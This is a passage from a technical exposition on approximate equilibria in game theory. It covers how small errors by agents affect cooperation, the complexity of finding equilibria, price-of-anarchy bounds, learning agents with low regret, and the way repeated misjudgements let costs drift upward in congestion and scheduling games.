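Constant defection is also an ε-equilibrium, so this argument alone does not predict cooperation. Radner gave a further reason to expect it in 1986, which Friedman and Oprea develop in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012). A player that plans to defect only in the last round does nearly as well as possible no matter when its opponent plans to start defecting. If the opponent defects earlier, the player misses a gain of 4 from defecting first and loses another 4 by cooperating once against a defector, a total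 of 8 regardless of the game's length. A player that defects too early loses 6 for every round of cooperation it cuts off.

Friedman and Oprea tested this on students, pairing them at random for 60-second periods. In some sessions, the students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In others, the computer divided each period into eight rounds. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, with the prediction from one family of ε-equilibria in brackets.

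| Lone defector's payoff | Payoff when both defect | Continuous play | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% (97%) | 75% (59%) |
| 18 | 4 | 89% (96%) | 50% (47%) |
| 14 | 8 | 91% (90%) | 0% (0%) |
| 18 | 8 | 81% (87%) | 0% (0%) |

In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60 while keeping the length of the period and the potential earnings the same. Pairs hardly cooperated with two or four rounds, but with 60 they cooperated almost as much as in continuous play. The most a player could lose by waiting to defect fell from 3 points at four rounds to 0.2 at 60, when a full period of cooperation was worth 10. In continuous play, defecting from mutual cooperation almost never gained a student as much as one cent, so any errors were small. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other ε-equilibria would give other predictions and that they do not fully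 justify their choice. But the follow-up sessions are good evidence, because the model predicted their results without refitting.

Such cooperation can benefit the players and harm others. In Radner's original paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, firms restrict output to keep prices high at their customers' expense. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, it has ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome, so adding agents in this model makes the result easier to predict.

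How long cooperation can last also depends on how players value the last-round gain. As Mailath and colleagues explain, Radner considered players who average over only the remaining rounds. In the example above with an ε of 0.01, such players can ignore a gain of 4 as long as at least 400 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two such players could cooperate for the first 601 and then defect to the end.

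Cooperation can even survive one large error. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) studies strategies that punish a first defection for a limited number of rounds and then return to cooperation. In one of its 20-round examples, one player discounts each successive round by 10% and the other by 55%. If the patient player defects in round 1, a punishment of 1 to 15 rounds works, but if the impatient player does, the punishment must last at least 3 rounds. The patient player determines how large ε must be, because that player discounts a last-round gain less.

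### Finding an equilibrium and predicting play

To use an equilibrium as a prediction, an observer first has to find it, which can be very hard if there are many actions. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about log(n)/ε² of its n actions. A computer can find one by trying every set of actions of that size. Awasthi and colleagues reduce the number for stable games to about

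(Δ/ε)² × log(1 + 1/Δ) × log n.

If ε is 0.01 and Δ is 0.04, the multiplier of log n falls from 10,000 to about 52, ignoring constant factors. This greatly reduces the number of sets to try, which grows roughly as n raised to the number of actions in each set.

The proof works by showing that a stable equilibrium cannot spread a player's probability thinly over very many actions. Suppose it did, and evenly. If we split those actions into two groups at random, each of the opponent's actions would earn almost the same payoff against either group. The player could move Δ of probability from one group to the other without loss, because all the actions it uses at equilibrium have the same expected payoff. The opponent could then gain less than ε by changing its strategy. The result would be an ε-equilibrium too far from the exact one for the game to be stable.

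When Δ is below about 2ε, players need only about 1/ε actions, however large n is, to reach an equilibrium whose error is proportional to ε. Under weaker stability, the number of actions needed can grow with n. Awasthi and colleagues construct stable games with ε = Δ²/32 in which every ε-equilibrium uses at least (1 − Δ) log₂ n actions. With a million actions and a Δ of 0.1, that is at least 18. This lower bound nearly matches their upper bound, so no method that relies on small sets of actions can do much better across all stable games.

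An observer who finds any ε-equilibrium of a stable game can use it to predict play. If the players are also at an ε-equilibrium, they are within 2Δ of the observer's prediction, because both are within Δ of the same exact equilibrium. Stability does not limit how far play can be from the prediction if the players keep changing their strategies and never reach an ε-equilibrium.

Beyond a certain point, stability also no longer makes the search easier. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2018) show that when Δ is 8ε^(1/4), finding an ε-equilibrium is as hard as finding an (8ε)^(1/4)-equilibrium of an arbitrary game. They take an arbitrary game, shrink the differences between its payoffs, and give each player one extra action that it will use nearly all the time. The new game is stable because the players rarely enter the original one. Δ can therefore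 be small even when it is very uncertain what players do in rare situations.

### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

Sometimes the players optimize exactly, but the observer's model of their payoffs is inaccurate. Balcan and Braverman give the example of two companies whose profits depend on the future price of oil. They call a game *(ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable* if, after any change of at most ε in each payoff, every equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original.

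The condition also covers players who misjudge their payoffs and then choose whatever looks best. Balcan and Braverman prove that it holds exactly when players who use only actions within 2ε of the best one must be within Δ of an equilibrium. The factor is 2 because two misjudgements of ε can add up. An ordinary ε-equilibrium is more permissive because it allows a player to use a very bad action if it does so rarely.

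Suppose one action always pays 0.1 less than the other. Players who misjudge each payoff by less than 0.05 will never choose the worse action, so their errors have no effect. Players who tolerate an average loss of 0.05 may choose it half the time. The same game can therefore stay at equilibrium when players slightly misjudge payoffs, but move far from it when they accept small losses.

Perturbation stability requires play to be near some equilibrium, but not always the same one, so it implies less about welfare. In another of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two friends each either stay home, which is worth ½, or go to one of several meeting places, which is worth 1 if the other is there and 0 if not. The game is perturbation-stable for small errors, but its equilibria include both staying home, with a total welfare of 1, and both going to the same place, with a total welfare of 2. An observer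 who knows only that the friends are near an equilibrium cannot tell which of these to expect.

Conversely, a large Δ need not mean much harm. In Balcan and Braverman's public goods game, each of two players contributes a whole number of dollars, and each gets back 75 cents for every dollar that either contributes. A contributor loses 25 cents on each dollar, so players who know their payoffs exactly contribute nothing. This remains the only equilibrium if each payoff is off by less than 12.5 cents. If a player overestimates the payoff from contributing one dollar by slightly more than 25 cents, that player contributes it, and the variation distance from the old equilibrium jumps to 1, the same as if the player had contributed $99. But the contributor loses only 25 cents and the other player gains 75, so together they are better off.

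### Checking the condition, and larger groups

Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that estimates Δ for two-player games in which the payoffs always sum to the same amount. It runs in a reasonable time unless ε is very small. But total welfare in these games cannot change, so stability matters least in them for the group as a whole.

In other two-player games, checking stability means ruling out distant ε-equilibria, which appears to be hard. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) turns a hard computational problem into a game that has two distant ε-equilibria if the problem has a perfect solution, and only ones close together if every solution falls well short. It measures distance by the largest difference in any single action's probability, but the obstacle is much the same. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that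 an approximate version of finding a second equilibrium is as hard as finding a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random network, which nobody knows how to do quickly. An analyst can still show that a particular game is unstable by finding one bad ε-equilibrium, as in the A/B game. Showing that none exists usually requires the game to have a special feature, such as an action that is better by a clear margin whatever the others do.

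The guarantees of Awasthi and colleagues and of Balcan and Braverman apply to two-player games. With many agents, even finding an approximate equilibrium can be computationally infeasible. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that for some fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. This is true even if each agent has only two actions and interacts with at most three others. The proof covers games in general, so stable ones may be easier. But in a large system without special structure, neither an observer nor the agents can count on computing where near-equilibrium play would lead.

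## How the price of anarchy changes when agents are slightly off

It may be possible to put a bound on how bad the outcome can be for a large group of agents that make small errors, even when nobody can compute which outcome they will reach. Roughgarden's smoothness method does this for many games. It compares any state the agents might reach with the best state for the group, and requires only that each agent be close to its own best response.

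### The smoothness inequality

Let C(s) be the social cost of a state s, C_i(s) the cost to agent i, and s* a state with the lowest possible social cost. If agent i alone switches from its action in s to its action in s*, call its new cost C_i(s*_i, s_−i). A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth*, with μ below 1, if every state s satisfies

Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up separate switches, one per agent, each made while everyone else stays at s. Roughgarden's main definition demands the inequality for every pair of states, but he notes that a single best state s* is enough for his results. If s is a Nash equilibrium, then

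C(s) = Σ C_i(s)

≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i), because no agent can gain by switching

≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), because the game is smooth.

Moving μC(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*), which bounds the price of anarchy. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only in its second line. The smoothness inequality holds in every state, so it still holds when agents make errors.

In *affine* congestion games, a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are not negative. Take a road with a cost of x, and suppose z agents use it in s and y agents use it in s*. Each of those y agents, switching alone, would find at most z + 1 users there, including itself. The road therefore adds at most y(z + 1) to the left side, and for all whole numbers

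y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Each road contributes y² to C(s*) and z² to C(s), so summing over the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3), or 2.5.

### Adding a small error

Now let each agent's cost be up to 1 + ε times that of its best alternative. The second line of the proof gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the result becomes

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)) × C(s*).

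The error also appears in the denominator because a higher-cost state raises the cost of the alternatives too, so the same relative error allows a larger absolute error. As ε approaches 1/μ − 1, μ(1 + ε) approaches 1 and the bound grows without limit. When μ(1 + ε) equals 1, C(s) cancels from both sides of the inequality, which then holds however large C(s) is.

For affine congestion games, the bound on the price of anarchy is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). This is 2.5 for exact agents (ε = 0), about 2.54 when ε is 0.01, 2.89 at 0.1 and 4 at 1/3. Roughgarden's paper has 5 − 5ε in the numerator, a misprint that would make the bound fall as errors grow.

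The bound rises gradually, but the outcome can change abruptly. Christodoulou and colleagues use a game with three agents and six roads to prove that the bound is the best possible for ε up to 1/3. The travel time on each of the roads α1, α2 and α3 equals the number of agents using that road, and on β1, β2 and β3 it is γ times that number. Each agent can take its own pair of roads, such as α1 and β1 for agent 1, or a long route made up of the other two α-roads and the next agent's β-road.

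Each agent's cost is 1 + γ if everyone takes their own pair and 4 + γ if everyone takes the long route. An agent that switched alone from the long route to its own pair would have a cost of 3 + 2γ. With γ = 1, staying and switching both cost 5, so the long routes are an exact equilibrium. Each agent's cost would be 2 if everyone took their own pair, which gives the ratio of 2.5.

If γ is about 0.951 instead, an agent's own pair has a lower cost whatever the others do, so exact agents reach the best state, at a cost of 1.951 each. But if all three are on the long routes, each has a cost of 4.951 and would reduce it by only 1% by switching alone. Agents that ignore reductions of 1% can stay there, at 2.54 times the best cost. Together they forgo reductions of 0.147 and lose 9, an amplification factor of about 61. As γ approaches 1, the forgone reductions approach zero while the loss stays at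 9.

This is a smooth version of the A/B game. Tiny errors can still cause a large loss, but smoothness limits that loss relative to the best possible cost. Errors can also move agents from a good equilibrium to a bad one, as long as both are within the bound.

The same proof also compares the harm from agents' choices with the harm from extra demand. Roughgarden shows that with exact agents, an equilibrium of an affine congestion game costs at most as much as the best state of the same game with two copies of every agent. Repeating his argument with errors of size ε shows that the ratio of the two costs is at most 5(1 + ε)/(5 − ε), which is about 1.01 for errors of 1% and 1.12 for errors of 10%.

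### The best and worst outcomes in congestion games

The parameters that give the best bound for exact agents are not always the best for inexact ones. Christodoulou and colleagues use λ = (z² + 3z + 1)/(2z + 1) and μ = 1/(2z + 1), where z is any positive whole number. Setting z = 1 gives the 5/3 and 1/3 above. Setting z = 2 weakens the bound for exact agents to 2.75 but improves it for any ε above 1/3. At ε = 2, z = 1 gives no bound, while z = 3 gives 14.25. Choosing the best z for each ε gives the exact worst case.

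They also study *non-atomic* games, in which each agent is too small to affect traffic, like one driver in a city. A switching agent adds nothing to the load, so the inequality to satisfy is yz ≤ y² + z²/4, which gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. The price of anarchy is 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε) for ε up to 1, and at most (1 + ε)² for larger ε.

The price of stability falls as ε grows. For ε up to 1, it is at most (1 + √3)/(ε + √3) for ordinary agents and exactly 4/((3 − ε)(1 + ε)) for tiny ones.

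| ε | Price of anarchy, ordinary agents | Price of stability, ordinary agents (at most) | Price of anarchy, tiny agents | Price of stability, tiny agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.00 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Pigou's network, a standard example with two parallel roads, shows where the improvement comes from. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Drivers who always minimize their own travel time all take the second road, because it is never slower, and the average trip takes an hour. Sending half of them down each road would cut the average to 45 minutes. Drivers who tolerate a 10% longer trip will stay on the first road as long as at least 91% of the traffic is on the second, so the average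 trip can be as short as 55 minutes. If drivers tolerate a trip up to twice as long (ε = 1), the even split is an ε-equilibrium.

The price of stability describes the best outcome that the agents' tolerance permits, but it does not imply that they will reach that outcome. Without a navigation service or some other guide, drivers with a tolerance of 10% might instead all stay on the second road.

### Comparing careless agents with exact ones

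When agents make small errors, the price of anarchy compares the social cost of their behavior with the lowest possible social cost, so it combines the loss from their errors with the loss that exact agents would also cause. The effect of the errors can be measured separately in non-atomic congestion games, because all exact equilibria of such a game have the same social cost. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) work out how far the social cost of an ε-equilibrium can be from that of an exact equilibrium.

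One construction, shown here with convenient numbers, has 19 roads in a circle and 19 groups of drivers, with each driver too small to affect traffic alone. Each group contributes one unit of traffic, and a circle road takes as many minutes to cross as it carries units of traffic. A group can take ten consecutive circle roads, or the other nine plus a private road that always takes 9 minutes. If every group takes the route with the private road, each circle road carries 9 units and the trip takes 9 × 9 + 9 = 90 minutes. Switching to the ten-road route would also take 90 minutes, so this is an exact equilibrium. If every group takes the ten-road route instead, the trip takes 100 minutes, and a driver who switched would take 99. Each driver is then passing up a saving of only 1 minute, but the trip is 10 minutes longer than in the exact equilibrium, so the amplification factor is 10.

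No affine non-atomic game can do worse with errors of this size. For ε up to 1/3, the largest possible ratio of careless to exact cost is

1/(1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))).

Errors of 1% can raise the total cost by 11%, and errors of 0.01% can raise it by 1%. The worst-case amplification factor is about 1/√ε, which grows without limit as the error ε shrinks, but the added cost still falls to zero. The price-of-anarchy bound alone is too loose to show this. At an ε of 1%, it allows the total cost to be 35% higher with inexact agents than with exact ones, and it still allows 33% as ε approaches zero.

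The ordinary agents in the three-agent game don't have this protection, because their loss stays at 9 however small the errors are. Even for tiny agents, the protection weakens when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If delays can rise with the d-th power of traffic, the largest change is about √(dε) for small errors ε. With d = 4 and errors of 1%, the exact formula gives a possible increase of about 24%.

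Errors can help by a similar amount. Cheng and Jiang join ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. Exact drivers take the variable road in every copy, so each trip takes 10 hours. Suppose instead that each tenth of the drivers takes the fixed road in a different copy and the variable road in the other nine. Every trip then takes 9.1 hours, which is about 1% longer than the best response of 9 hours but 9% shorter than the trip exact drivers make.

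The shape of the network also matters. *Series-parallel* networks can be built by repeatedly joining smaller ones end to end or side by side. In such a network with a single origin and destination, errors of ε can raise the total cost by at most a fraction ε. Adding a road that connects two parallel routes is enough to make a network no longer series-parallel. Cheng and Jiang find networks of that type in which the change in total cost is of order √ε in both directions, even though no route has more than three roads.

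### Agents that learn

Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle on one state. Roughgarden's argument still applies, because the smoothness inequality holds in every round. In round t, let δ_i be the amount agent i would have saved by playing its part of the best state, s*_i, with the others' actions unchanged. Then

C(s_t) = Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + Σ δ_i ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s_t) + Σ δ_i,

where the other agents' actions are those of round t. After collecting the C(s_t) terms and averaging over all rounds,

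average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*) + (sum of average regrets)/(1 − μ).

Regret can replace δ_i because it compares an agent's cost with that of the best fixed action, and s*_i is one of the fixed actions. In affine congestion games 1/(1 − μ) is 1.5, so each unit of regret can raise the average cost at most 1.5 units above the guarantee of 2.5 times the optimum. With simple learning algorithms, an agent's average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and so does the excess over the guarantee.

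The 1.5 limits only how far the total cost can rise above the guarantee of 2.5 times the best cost, so it is not an amplification factor. If the agents in the three-agent game stay on the long routes with γ at 0.951, their regrets sum to 0.147 a round. The best state costs 5.853, so the bound is 2.5 × 5.853 + 1.5 × 0.147 = 14.853, which equals the agents' actual cost. The regrets add only 0.22 to the bound, but the agents' cost is 9 higher than it would be for exact agents, and most of that increase lies below the guarantee.

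Agents can have no regret and still do worse than at any equilibrium that exact agents would reach without randomising. In an example from Roughgarden, four agents each choose one of six roads, numbered 0 to 5, and each agent's delay equals the number of agents on its road. At an exact equilibrium they choose four different roads and each has a delay of 1. Suppose they instead cycle through all the states in which they use exactly the three even roads or exactly the three odd ones, with two agents sharing one road. Each agent's delay averages 1.5, and would also have averaged 1.5 if it had stayed on any one road throughout, so no agent has any regret. Such a pattern is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over states in which no agent would gain on average by committing to one action in advance. Roughgarden's *extension theorem* shows that every smoothness bound holds equally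 for these patterns.

Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, identify exactly which patterns of play the bounds cover. Individual agents may have positive regret, as long as all the agents' regrets, each measured against that agent's part in the best state, sum to zero or less. Agents that do better than their fixed alternatives can therefore offset another agent's mistakes. An auditor who wants to use the bounds needs to measure every agent, even though not every agent has to learn well.

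### When learning adds no further harm

Roughgarden calls a class of games *tight* if its worst unrandomised equilibrium is as bad as the best smoothness bound allows. He proves that congestion games are tight for every choice of non-negative, non-decreasing cost functions. In the worst case over such a class, learning agents with vanishing regret do no more harm than agents at an exact unrandomised equilibrium, even though that equilibrium is a stricter condition than low regret.

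*On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (Bilò, 2014) shows that, for every fractional error ε, the worst ε-equilibrium without randomisation is as bad as the worst coarse correlated equilibrium with the same error. The proof covers a broad generalisation of congestion games, in which agents can differ in size, care about one another's costs, and face costs that fall as more agents share a resource. It also covers some measures of social cost that smoothness cannot handle, such as the cost to the worst-off agent. In these games, a bound on the harm from steady small errors also holds for erratic errors of the same average size.

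Smoothness bounds are not tight for *parallel links*, where each agent picks one road from a set of alternatives. Roughgarden reports that with affine costs and equal agents, the price of anarchy without randomisation is exactly 4/3. But four agents choosing among six roads can reach a pattern of play in which none has regret and the cost is 1.5 times the best possible. A smoothness bound would have to cover that pattern, so no smoothness proof can reach 4/3. The general bound of 2.5 still applies, because these are affine congestion games, but the 4/3 guarantee does not automatically hold when agents learn.

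### Where the protection fails

For payoffs, the smoothness inequality becomes

Σ Π_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s),

where Π_i is agent i's payoff and W is welfare. Exact agents then get at least λ/(1 + μ) of the highest possible welfare, and agents with a fractional error of ε get at least (1 − ε)λ/(1 + μ(1 − ε)). In some auctions where bidders compete for several items at once, λ and μ are both 1. The guarantee is then 50% for exact bidders, 49.7% with errors of 1%, and 47.4% with errors of 10%. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (2023) finds a similarly gentle decline by another method, in which a bidder's guaranteed efficiency falls by a factor of 1 − ε.

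The A/B game also satisfies the inequality, but the resulting guarantee is weak. When both agents play B, each would get 0.0101 by switching alone to A, so the left side is 0.0202. The right side is 2λ − 0.02μ, so λ can be at most 0.0101 + 0.01μ. Under Roughgarden's main definition, μ must be positive here, and the guarantee is only about 1% of the optimum. Exact agents achieve the full optimum, so the exact price of anarchy is 1 and does not reveal this weakness.

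The looser definition, which uses only the best state, allows a negative μ and gives a more informative answer. With λ = 1/9,900 and μ = −9,899/9,900, the game satisfies the inequality and λ/(1 + μ) is 1, a perfect guarantee for exact agents. But the regret bound divides by 1 + μ, so each unit of regret can now lower welfare by 9,900 units, which is the amplification factor of the A/B game. A perfect guarantee for exact agents is therefore little assurance for careless ones unless the multiplier on their regrets is also small.

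Some games have no finite parameters. In *network formation* games, agents pay for links and want to be few steps away from everyone else. A disconnected network has infinite cost. If one agent switches to its links in the best network while the others keep their current ones, the resulting network may be disconnected, which makes the left side of the inequality infinite. Researchers have bounded the price of anarchy for exact equilibria of these games by considering switches tailored to each equilibrium, but those proofs do not automatically extend to approximate play or to learning.

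The guarantee for affine congestion games also requires a and b to be nonnegative. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that without this restriction the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if every delay that can occur is positive. For example, if each road in the three-agent game with γ = 1 costs x − 0.99 instead of x, the long routes are still an equilibrium, at 2.03 per agent, but own pairs now cost only 0.02. The ratio rises from 2.5 to about 101. An engineer who fits straight lines to measured delays could easily get a negative constant, and the guarantee of 2.5 would then no longer apply.

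Payoffs with no common unit pose a further problem. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that rescaling one agent's payoffs changes total welfare and the smoothness parameters without changing anyone's incentives. They propose measuring welfare by a weighted product of payoffs instead of a sum, and develop a matching version of smoothness. Their bounds do not depend on how each agent's payoffs are scaled and also cover coarse correlated equilibria.

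### Recent work on learning agents

The repeated games above reset after every round. In most applications of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, an action also changes the situation that agents face next. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) extends the guarantee to such settings. The comparison is between an agent's current action in each situation and a fixed alternative, assuming that everyone follows their current policies afterwards. An agent's shortfall by this measure comes from its regret in each situation and its error in estimating how valuable the future will be under current policies.

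D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard types of learning algorithm drive the shortfall to zero. For one of them, the expected shortfall falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of training episodes, so a tenfold improvement may take a thousand times as many episodes. If the game satisfies a version of smoothness adapted to changing situations, Roughgarden's argument gives a welfare guarantee in each situation. An agent that misjudges the future can thus weaken the guarantee even if it chooses perfectly given its estimates.

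Other work allows the game to change. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies a version of smoothness to agents that observe some context before acting. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that perform about as well as a benchmark whose action can change over time, which is a harder standard than the best fixed action. In affine congestion games and some auctions, the worst-case welfare guarantee is no better for these agents than for ordinary learners, because it must cover bad equilibria that more capable learning does not remove.

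*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends computing the price of anarchy before blaming a learning algorithm for poor results. It attributes a gap up to the price of anarchy to the system's design, and only a larger gap to a failure of learning. This rule is useful, but it needs the price of anarchy of the specific game. Agents stuck on the long routes incur 2.54 times the best cost. Compared with 2.5, the price of anarchy for affine congestion games as a class, almost all of that gap would be attributed to design. But the price of anarchy of their own game is 1, so nearly all of the gap is due to their errors. Even with the right figure, the rule can miss the effect of errors in a game with several equilibria, because errors may have moved the agents from the best equilibrium to the worst.

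Piliouras and colleagues make a broader criticism by showing that the unrandomised equilibria behind the worst-case bounds for congestion games are unstable, so agents that learn gradually will almost never reach them. In the three-agent game with γ = 1, the long routes are an equilibrium only while both other agents always take them. If the others each take their own pair with a small probability q, an agent gains about 4q by switching to its own pair. This makes 2.5 a pessimistic forecast for exact learners. But agents that ignore savings of 1% will stay on the long routes until q exceeds roughly 1.2%, so the instability is less reassuring when agents are slightly careless.

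A learning algorithm can have no regret and still settle on actions when another action would be better regardless of what the other agents do. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that agents are playing sensibly, although it still limits the social cost in a smooth game. Agents whose learning steps are too large may not achieve low regret.

Choosing well at each move does not guarantee low regret either. Roughgarden cites games with λ = μ = 1 in which agents take turns making exact best responses, yet visit only states with 1/k of the best welfare, where k is the number of agents. Each agent is at its best response just after it moves, but later moves by others can make its choice far from optimal. The smoothness guarantee of one half of the best welfare requires the agents' total regret to be small, and taking turns does not ensure that.

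## How repeated small misjudgements move a system to a bad state

In the A/B game, small errors could keep both agents at B but could not move them there from A. In other games, a long series of small errors can move a group from its best state to one that is thousands of times worse. This can happen if agents keep moving and each misjudges its costs a little whenever it moves.

Balcan and colleagues measure this danger with the *price of uncertainty*. Play starts in some state S₀, and agents move one at a time. Before each move, an imaginary adversary picks the agent and distorts each cost it sees by a factor between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The agent then switches to the action that looks best. In a looser version, it may switch to any action that looks at least as good as its current one. The price of uncertainty is the largest value that

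cost(S_t)/cost(S₀)

can reach, over all starting states and all sequences of moves. The price of anarchy compares an outcome with the best possible state, but this ratio compares it with the state in which the agents began.

Each distortion applies to the true costs, so an agent's beliefs stay within ε of the truth even as the state drifts. An agent can overrate its current cost and underrate the alternative, so it may switch even when this raises its true cost by a factor of (1 + ε)², an increase of about 2% when ε is 1%. The analysis also covers costs that actually fluctuate, such as travel times that vary with the weather, because agents respond to them in the same way.

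### Why exact agents cannot drift far

Balcan and colleagues study *potential games*. These games have a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a value such that, whenever one agent changes its action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has one. It is calculated by adding the users of each resource one at a time and summing the costs they face on arrival. If users split a price of w equally, the first arrival pays w, the second w/2 and the third w/3, so k users contribute w(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). The order of arrival doesn't affect this sum, so any user can be counted as the last. When that user leaves, Φ falls by w/k, which is what the user was paying.

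If agents judge their costs correctly, every move lowers the mover's cost and therefore lowers the potential, Φ. Play can never return to an earlier state, so it must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. The potential also limits how far the total cost can rise along the way. When 1,000 agents split costs, Φ is always between 1 and about 7.5 times the total cost. Since Φ only falls, the total cost can never exceed about 7.5 times its starting value.

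Misjudgement removes this limit, because each move can now raise Φ by a factor of up to (1 + ε)². With ε at 1%, 100 moves could raise Φ about 7-fold, and 1,000 moves could raise it more than 400 million-fold. These figures are upper bounds, and how close play can come to them depends on how many harmful moves a game allows in a row.

### A million apparent improvements

Balcan and colleagues give an example in which one agent can make an enormous number of harmful moves. The agent travels through a series of stages and chooses between two roads at each. With 20 stages (40 roads) and an ε of 0.01, one road at every stage costs 1. The other costs 1 plus an excess that starts at 0.01 and doubles at each stage, reaching 5,242.88 at stage 20.

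The agent's route can be written as a binary number b, with a 0 for each lower-cost road, a 1 for each higher-cost road, and stage 1 as the last digit. The route's cost is exactly 20 + 0.01b. The agent starts at b = 0, with a cost of 20, and the adversary makes b count upwards.

Moving from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), for example, means switching from expensive to cheap roads at stages 1 to 3, which saves 0.07 in total, and from the cheap to the expensive road at stage 4, which adds 0.08. The true cost rises by 0.01. If the agent overestimates the cost of the cheap road at stage 4 by 1%, the two routes look equal, and a slightly larger error makes the new one look better. Every other step upwards works the same way. After 1,048,575 apparent improvements, the agent is on all 20 expensive roads and its cost is about 10,506, or 525 times what it was at the start.

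A person who reconsidered the route once a second would take 12 days to reach the bad state, and a program doing so every millisecond would take about 17 minutes. With more stages, far smaller errors are enough, but the number of moves soon becomes impractically large. With 50 stages and errors of one part in a billion, the cost could rise about 22,500-fold, but this would take 36 million years at one move a second.

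A single agent can accumulate this loss. The final loss of about 10,486 is the sum of 1,048,575 errors of 0.01 each, so the amplification factor is 1. Each error is small only relative to the agent's latest route. By the end, the agent is passing up a route that would cost 20. If it compared all the routes before each move, it would never choose one that cost more than 20 × 1.01², or about 20.4.

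### Jobs on two machines

In job scheduling, by contrast, agents that always choose what looks best can still do great harm through their interaction. Each agent has a computing job to run on one of two machines. Its cost is the total load on its chosen machine, and the social cost is the load on the busier machine. The machines are *unrelated*, meaning that a job can be quick on one and slow on the other. With only two machines, any move that looks like an improvement also looks like a best response.

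Balcan and colleagues prove that, if ε is more than 2/n, misjudgements can raise the social cost of n jobs by a factor of at least

(1 + ε)^(n/2) × (1 − 2/(εn)) + 2/(εn).

For 200 jobs and errors of 10%, this is about 12,400. The following schedule reaches exactly that figure. Each machine starts with 100 jobs that are quick there and add 0.01 each, so both loads are 1. The jobs move in pairs, one from each machine:

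1. A job on machine 1 would add 0.1 to machine 2. By switching, it would raise its own cost from 1 to 1.1, but a misjudgement of 10% hides the difference, so it switches. The load on machine 1 falls to 0.99.
2. A job on machine 2 now has a cost of 1.1. It would add 0.1 to machine 1, for a load of 1.09, so it switches, and it is right to do so. The load on machine 2 falls to 1.09 as well.

Each further pair of jobs moves in the same way, and its jobs are even slower on the other machine than the previous pair's were. If both loads are L before the pair moves, both are 1.1L − 0.01 afterwards. After 100 pairs, every job is on its slow machine and both loads are about 12,400.

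Only half of the moves involve an error, and the rest are exact best responses to the damage the errors have done. If we count each error once, when the job makes it, the erring jobs forgo about 12,400 in total. But every job bears the whole load of its machine, so the 200 jobs together lose about 2.48 million, an amplification factor of about 200.

The final state is also an exact Nash equilibrium. A job that returned alone to its quick machine would add 0.01 to a load as large as the one it left. The harm would therefore remain even if every agent judged perfectly from then on. An auditor who examined only the final state would find no agent making an error, even though errors led to it.

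The damage depends strongly on the size of the errors:

| Error ε | Rise in social cost under this schedule, 200 jobs |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 2% | 4.1 times |
| 5% | 105 times |
| 10% | 12,400 times |

At 1%, each arriving job adds only as much load as the departing one removes, so load doesn't build up. The example also depends on the machines being very unequal, since the last jobs to move add 0.01 to one machine and more than 1,100 to the other. If each job takes equally long on every machine, Balcan and colleagues show that the price of uncertainty is at most 2(1 + ε), or 2.2 for errors of 10%.

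### Best responses and mere improvements

The traveller in the road example was vulnerable because its 20 separate choices combined into about a million routes, each only slightly worse than the last. *Set-covering games* don't give agents such a long series of slightly worse options. Each of n agents joins one of m groups and splits the group's fixed cost equally with the other members. Balcan and colleagues prove that the total cost can rise by at most a factor of about (1 + ε)^(2mn) × log n, even if agents accept any apparent improvement.

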